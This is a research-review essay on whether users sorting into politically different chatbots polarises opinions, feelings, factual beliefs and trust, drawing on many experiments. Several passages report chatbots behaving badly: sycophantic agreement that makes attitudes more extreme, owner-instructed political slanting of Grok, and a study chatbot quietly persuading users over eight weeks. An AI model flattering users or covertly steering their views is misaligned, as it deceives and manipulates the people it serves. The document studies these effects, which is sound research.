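Even if each company balanced its own users' preferences, rival companies' models could still diverge if their users differed. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data and independent audits across the industry, but firms have commercial reasons to keep their data private and please their existing customers. Someone would also have to decide whose preferences to include in the shared data and how much to protect minorities. A market that relied on exit to satisfy different groups would then need some form of voice to keep its models from diverging.

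Models can also move apart because their owners want them to. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Grok's new system prompt told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive prompts xAI had used. The changes favoured conservative positions, and some came directly after Elon Musk had complained about an answer.

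Later versions changed too. Timoneda found that Grok 3, tested in February 2026, accommodated both liberals and conservatives in its answers on abortion, while Grok 4.3, tested in July, accommodated only conservatives. Outsiders can't tell whether the developer intended the change. If an owner's instructions give a model a political reputation, they could supply the initial difference the loop needs. Pooling users' ratings would then slow the loop but leave the instructions in place.

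## Do divided models divide what people believe?

Political differences between models matter to society mainly if they change what users believe or how users treat people who disagree. In short experiments, a single conversation with a chatbot can make people's opinions more or less extreme, change how they feel about the other party, or persuade them that a headline is false. But many of these changes faded within a month, and nobody appears to have given people rival political models for long enough to see whether they become more divided. The fear that sorting (the separation of users into different models by politics or values) will divide society therefore rests partly on analogy, especially with social media. Having nearly everyone use the same model would also carry risks.

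### Four kinds of division

Suppose our user talks to a chatbot that reasons from animal welfare, while her brother uses one that treats diet as a private choice. Over the next few years, four things might happen:

- Her opinions become more extreme. She used to want better conditions on farms, and now she wants to ban livestock farming.
- She comes to dislike people who eat meat, including her brother.
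- The two of them disagree about facts, such as whether fish feel pain.
- They no longer trust any of the same sources, so neither can show the other a mistake.

People often call all of these polarisation, but they can happen separately. She could want to ban livestock farming and still enjoy her brother's company, or agree with him about every fact but despise him.

Each kind of division could be a sorting externality, meaning a harm that people's choices of model impose on others. If opinions become more extreme, everyone may have to live with a government that can't reach compromises. Dislike hurts the people who are disliked, such as a job applicant whose politics annoy the interviewer. When people disagree about whether a vaccine is safe, some people who took no part in the argument will catch the disease. A source is more useful for settling disputes if both sides trust it, so everyone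 who abandons it makes it less useful to the rest. Disputes about facts and the loss of common sources both erode a shared epistemic baseline, the facts and trusted sources that people who disagree can still argue from.

Experiments on chatbots mostly measure the users, often minutes after a conversation. So even when an experiment shows that a chatbot changed someone's mind, researchers have to infer any harm to other people.

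### More extreme opinions

The most direct evidence that agreeable chatbots make opinions more extreme comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models, brief conversations with a chatbot that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed these conversations because the chatbot validated them. But the researchers traced the change in attitudes to the one-sided facts it gave. A model could therefore have this effect without flattering anyone, if it gave users only the facts that suited their side.

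In another experiment, with 1,968 people, GPT-4 weakened political attitudes but did not strengthen them (*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*). This conflicts with the previous finding about chatbots that agree with people, but there is better evidence that chatbots that disagree can moderate them. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had chatbots argue against the most polarised views of 1,035 people, and those views became less extreme. The main harm of sorting might therefore be that people no longer have these moderating conversations.

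In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for changes outside the laboratory, in 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment's slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by whether its phrases were more common in the speeches of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. "Gun violence" counted as liberal and "gas prices" as conservative.

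After ChatGPT's release, liberal-leaning commenters moved 0.003 points to the left and conservative-leaning commenters 0.003 points to the right, relative to the year before. These shifts are tiny on a two-point scale, but scores are so tightly bunched that a shift of this size would push a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. The shift was largest among people who seldom commented. Their comments also became longer and more predictable, as AI-written text tends to be. Replies that looked AI-written leaned towards the post they were answering, which Wang and colleagues attribute to sycophancy.

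But the way the study labelled people could have produced much of this shift. Wang and colleagues classified people as liberal or conservative using their comments from June to November 2021, which overlap with the autumn of the comparison year. For example, a slightly liberal person might have written about gun violence a lot that autumn, so that his average score was −0.006 then and −0.003 ever after. He moved 0.003 points to the right in the comparison year and didn't move in ChatGPT's year. Subtracting the first change from the second makes it look as if ChatGPT moved him 0.003 points to the left. In the same way, conservatives would appear to move to the right. This happens most to people who seldom comment, because a few comments decide their label. Wang and colleagues found the largest shift in this group. Labelling people by comments written before September 2021 would avoid the problem.

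The software for spotting AI-written comments also seems unreliable. It gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, although nine of the twelve months in the study came before ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues stress that they measured what people wrote, which may differ from what people believed. And since anyone in the forum could use the same product, ChatGPT, the study couldn't test what happens when people sort into different models.

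### Dislike of opponents

Comments on r/politics became slightly more civil after ChatGPT's release. On a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity was 0.173, and it fell by about 0.002. The labelling problem shouldn't affect this result much, because nobody was labelled by how toxic their comments were. But the midterm elections were three weeks before the release, and the end of the campaign may have calmed people down.

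Experiments have had larger effects. In September 2025, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. At random, the chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed. The researchers measured dislike as the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other, each on a scale from 0 to 100. That gap averaged 47.5 points before the conversation. The table compares three of the chatbots with the fourth, which belonged to the participant's own party and agreed:

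| Chatbot | Change in the warmth gap | Change in satisfaction (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 |

An opponent who agreed with participants reduced dislike the most, mainly by making them feel warmer towards the other party. A member of their own party who disagreed mostly made them feel cooler towards their own side, which isn't clearly an improvement. The effect of an opponent who disagreed disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly recognised the chatbot's position. Participants' own opinions didn't measurably change, so people can come to like their opponents better without moving closer to them on the issue. When the researchers asked again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had gone.

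People who sorted themselves by model would end up with roughly the chatbot that agreed with them and came from their own party, which was the one participants were most satisfied with. But the study had no control group that talked about something unrelated to politics, so we can't tell whether that chatbot made people dislike their opponents more or just didn't reduce the dislike they already felt.

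*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) did include such groups. In one of its five studies, Democrats talked for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican. Afterwards they rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among Democrats who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. In a later study, most of the gain disappeared within a week.

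Their other results suggest that AI could help people who avoid their opponents. On average, people found three minutes of talking about immigration with a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of reflecting on their own death. With a chatbot speaking for the other side, the figure was 5.1 minutes. Talking to this chatbot also made people somewhat more willing to meet a real opponent. Given a choice between the meeting and reflecting on death again, 67% of them chose the meeting, compared with 61% of those who had talked about cats and dogs.

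Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports experiments with 811 and 838 Americans in which a chatbot reduced polarisation, with effects that lasted a month. But a written text worked about as well, so the conversation itself may not have been essential.

These studies show that AI can reduce dislike by exposing people to the other side's views, but none shows that a chatbot from one's own side increases it. A longer trial gives some reason to worry, but only by analogy, because it studied personal relationships. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that after three weeks with a sycophantic AI, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. People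 who have less patience with others in general may have even less with those who vote differently.

### Disagreement about facts

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots from the same model. They restricted one to left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC and told it to express left-leaning principles. The other used outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart and had the opposite instructions. In all, 705 Americans rated how far they trusted eight political headlines, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated it again. In one study, 412 people used both chatbots, for four headlines each. In the other, 293 people chose a chatbot and used it throughout. The table shows the average change in trust on a five-point scale:

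| Headline and verdict | People who used both chatbots | People who chose one |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, and the chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Participants mostly believed the chatbot, even when it was on the other political side. But when it confirmed a true headline that was bad news for their side, they trusted the headline slightly more if they saw the chatbot as fairly moderate than if they saw it as politically distant.

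Models with opposing politics therefore needn't divide people about facts, as long as the models are accurate. These two gave correct verdicts on 80 to 91% of headlines, partly because the researchers had told both to consult fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. A company selling a chatbot to one party's supporters might leave out that instruction. Its customers would probably believe the chatbot's mistakes, since participants accepted many wrong verdicts as well as correct ones.

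When people could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Their ratings of news headlines are the closest we have to direct evidence on whether this sorting affects which facts people believe. At the start, liberals and conservatives trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press about equally. After a chatbot had correctly confirmed those headlines, conservatives trusted them less than liberals did. He and colleagues report no such gap in a separate study where people used both chatbots. The gap was small, and the two studies recruited different people, so choosing a chatbot may not have caused it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning who gets a choice.

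### Loss of commonly trusted sources

A chatbot can settle an argument only if both sides are willing to believe it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested what happens when people hear that a chatbot favours the other party. The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the opposing party, and saw a picture of Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. ChatGPT then tried to change all the participants' minds.

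Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the warning, it fell by 0.86, or 28% less. Without the warning, 34% of people gave up the misconception entirely, compared with 22% of those who read it. People who read the warning also argued more, and afterwards they trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less.

A partisan reputation could spread this problem to people who never chose a partisan model. If Democrats mostly use Claude and Republicans mostly use Grok, each product may come to seem partisan, and people on the other side may discount its answers even when they are right. But ChatGPT kept most of its power to persuade, and participants in He and colleagues' experiments accepted corrections from chatbots they saw as politically distant. They may have resisted less because they had asked about a headline, while the chatbot in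 DiGiuseppe and Robison's study was trying to change participants' minds.

Both experiments measured trust within a single session, so they can't show whether people who use different chatbots for years lose their shared trust in newspapers, scientists or government statistics. The fear that they will is based on an analogy with partisan news and social media.

### Three months on Facebook, eight weeks with a chatbot

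Around the 2020 US election, Brendan Nyhan, Jaime Settle and colleagues worked with Meta to run an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. Typical users got about half of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups. For three months, the researchers cut this content by about a third for a random part of the sample. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that these people saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language. But eight measures of their attitudes didn't detectably change, including dislike of opponents, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims. The experiment was precise enough to rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread).

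Related experiments put Facebook feeds in chronological order or removed reshared posts. They didn't detectably change polarisation either, though people who saw no reshared posts knew less about the news.

The effects of chatbots may be just as small in ordinary use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they divided the participants into three groups for the next eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

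Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 achieved by one open attempt. Quiet persuasion had few opportunities. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Other political subjects came up even less often, with abortion, for example, featuring in 0.04% of conversations. Velez and colleagues cite a count by Anthropic in which 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, policy or social issues.

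Politics may come up more often in chatbot conversations around elections. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for political information.

The comparison with Facebook is reassuring, but chatbots differ from feeds in ways that weaken it. People who scroll past a post may hardly read it, while people who ask a chatbot a political question want the answer, and the open attempt shows how much one conversation can influence someone. A feed also includes other people, some of whom object. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* cites a finding by the Collective Intelligence Project that social platforms were nearly three times as likely as conversations with AI to make users doubt their beliefs.

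Removing like-minded content might also fail to undo the effects of years of exposure to it. On X in 2023, switching people from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one for seven weeks made their political opinions more conservative, but switching others the other way had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected dislike of the other party. The Facebook experiment is better evidence about the effect of reducing like-minded content than about the effect of introducing it.

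Finally, these experiments changed what some individuals saw, while nearly everyone around them continued as before. If half the country moved to one model and half to another, politicians and journalists might start writing for two audiences. Experiments on scattered individuals could not detect that effect.

### One model for everyone

If everyone used the same model, they couldn't sort themselves by model, but they would share its mistakes. Suppose two models each judge 90 of every 100 headlines correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81 headlines, one will be wrong on 18, and both will be wrong on one. If everyone uses the same model, they all get the wrong answer on ten headlines. If half use each, the two halves get conflicting answers on 18 headlines, but everyone gets the wrong answer on only one. Division therefore produces more disagreement about facts,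 but it also makes errors easier to discover if people compare answers. That benefit shrinks if the models learned from similar text and make the same mistakes.

A dominant model can also influence opinions without making mistakes. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which factually accurate AI summaries of history, written in response to neutral questions, subtly shifted readers' opinions. If readers used several models with different slants, those shifts might partly cancel out.

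The results from Velez and colleagues suggest that a hidden instruction is a weak way for the owner of a dominant model to deliberately shift opinions. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by an estimated one percentage point, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. One open conversation changed it by 21 points. Even if the one-point estimate is right, a model used by half of all voters would change the overall result by only half a point, though that could decide a close election. An owner could also slant the model's training and cover many subjects for years, which the experiment didn't test.

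Competition gives users some protection here. People whose chatbot had been arguing with them rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using or recommend it. They might leave if they had a good alternative, but if only one model were widely used, its owner would lose very little by annoying them.

A single model may also narrow people's opinions and ideas. Ghosh and colleagues review evidence that alignment training cut the entropy of models' answers, a measure of how varied they are, by about half. For a model that chooses evenly among 16 answers, halving the entropy from four bits to two is equivalent to leaving it only four answers. They also cite an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT had ideas more like one another's than people who used a different creativity tool did. Each person's own ideas were still as varied as before, so nobody could have noticed the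 narrowing by looking at their own work.

### Several perspectives at once

Ghosh and colleagues blame part of this narrowing on the design of chatbots, which give an apparently finished answer in a single confident voice. They argue that this leads people to think less for themselves, strengthens political biases and hides the variety of human values. They propose showing several characters at once. In their mock-up, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher answer the same question separately, and the user can follow any of them further or change who takes part.

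Andrew Hall suggested side-by-side answers for political questions, and Ghosh and colleagues would apply the idea much more widely. If our user asked whether it is wrong to eat meat, the Philosopher might defend a duty to animals while the Skeptic questioned it and the Fact Checker corrected both. Her brother could see the same exchange, so they would know the same arguments even if they reached different conclusions.

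This could preserve a shared base of knowledge without forcing everyone to accept the same verdict, but it remains largely untested. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly evaluated such systems with automatic scores or expert judgments, and know little about how people would use them over time. The nearest evidence comes from chatbots that ask probing questions instead of giving answers. In a trial with 94 university students, those who used one got higher marks on their research projects and scored higher on reflective thinking, but that chatbot used a single voice rather than several.

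Four characters generated by one model may also share its blind spots. If the Skeptic and the Optimist repeat the same mistake, a user could reasonably but wrongly take their agreement as confirmation. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did. A company could use the characters to steer people towards a conclusion while appearing to give them a choice.

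Characters that do disagree may exaggerate how far apart people are. Lira Luttges and colleagues gave their partisan chatbots a survey about green products that real Democrats and Republicans had answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The real Democrats averaged 4.15 and the Republicans 3.73, while the chatbots scored 4.58 and 3.08. The chatbots were about three and a half times as far apart as the people they represented. Talking to the Republican chatbot still made Democrats' beliefs about Republicans more accurate, because they had started with an even more exaggerated picture. Someone who started with a realistic picture could come away with a less accurate one.

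Users would also have to put up with the extra reading and the disagreement. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants found the conversations that most reduced dislike less satisfying than those with an agreeable chatbot from their own party. A company that showed several perspectives by default would risk losing users to a rival that agreed with them, unless the rival also had to show several perspectives.
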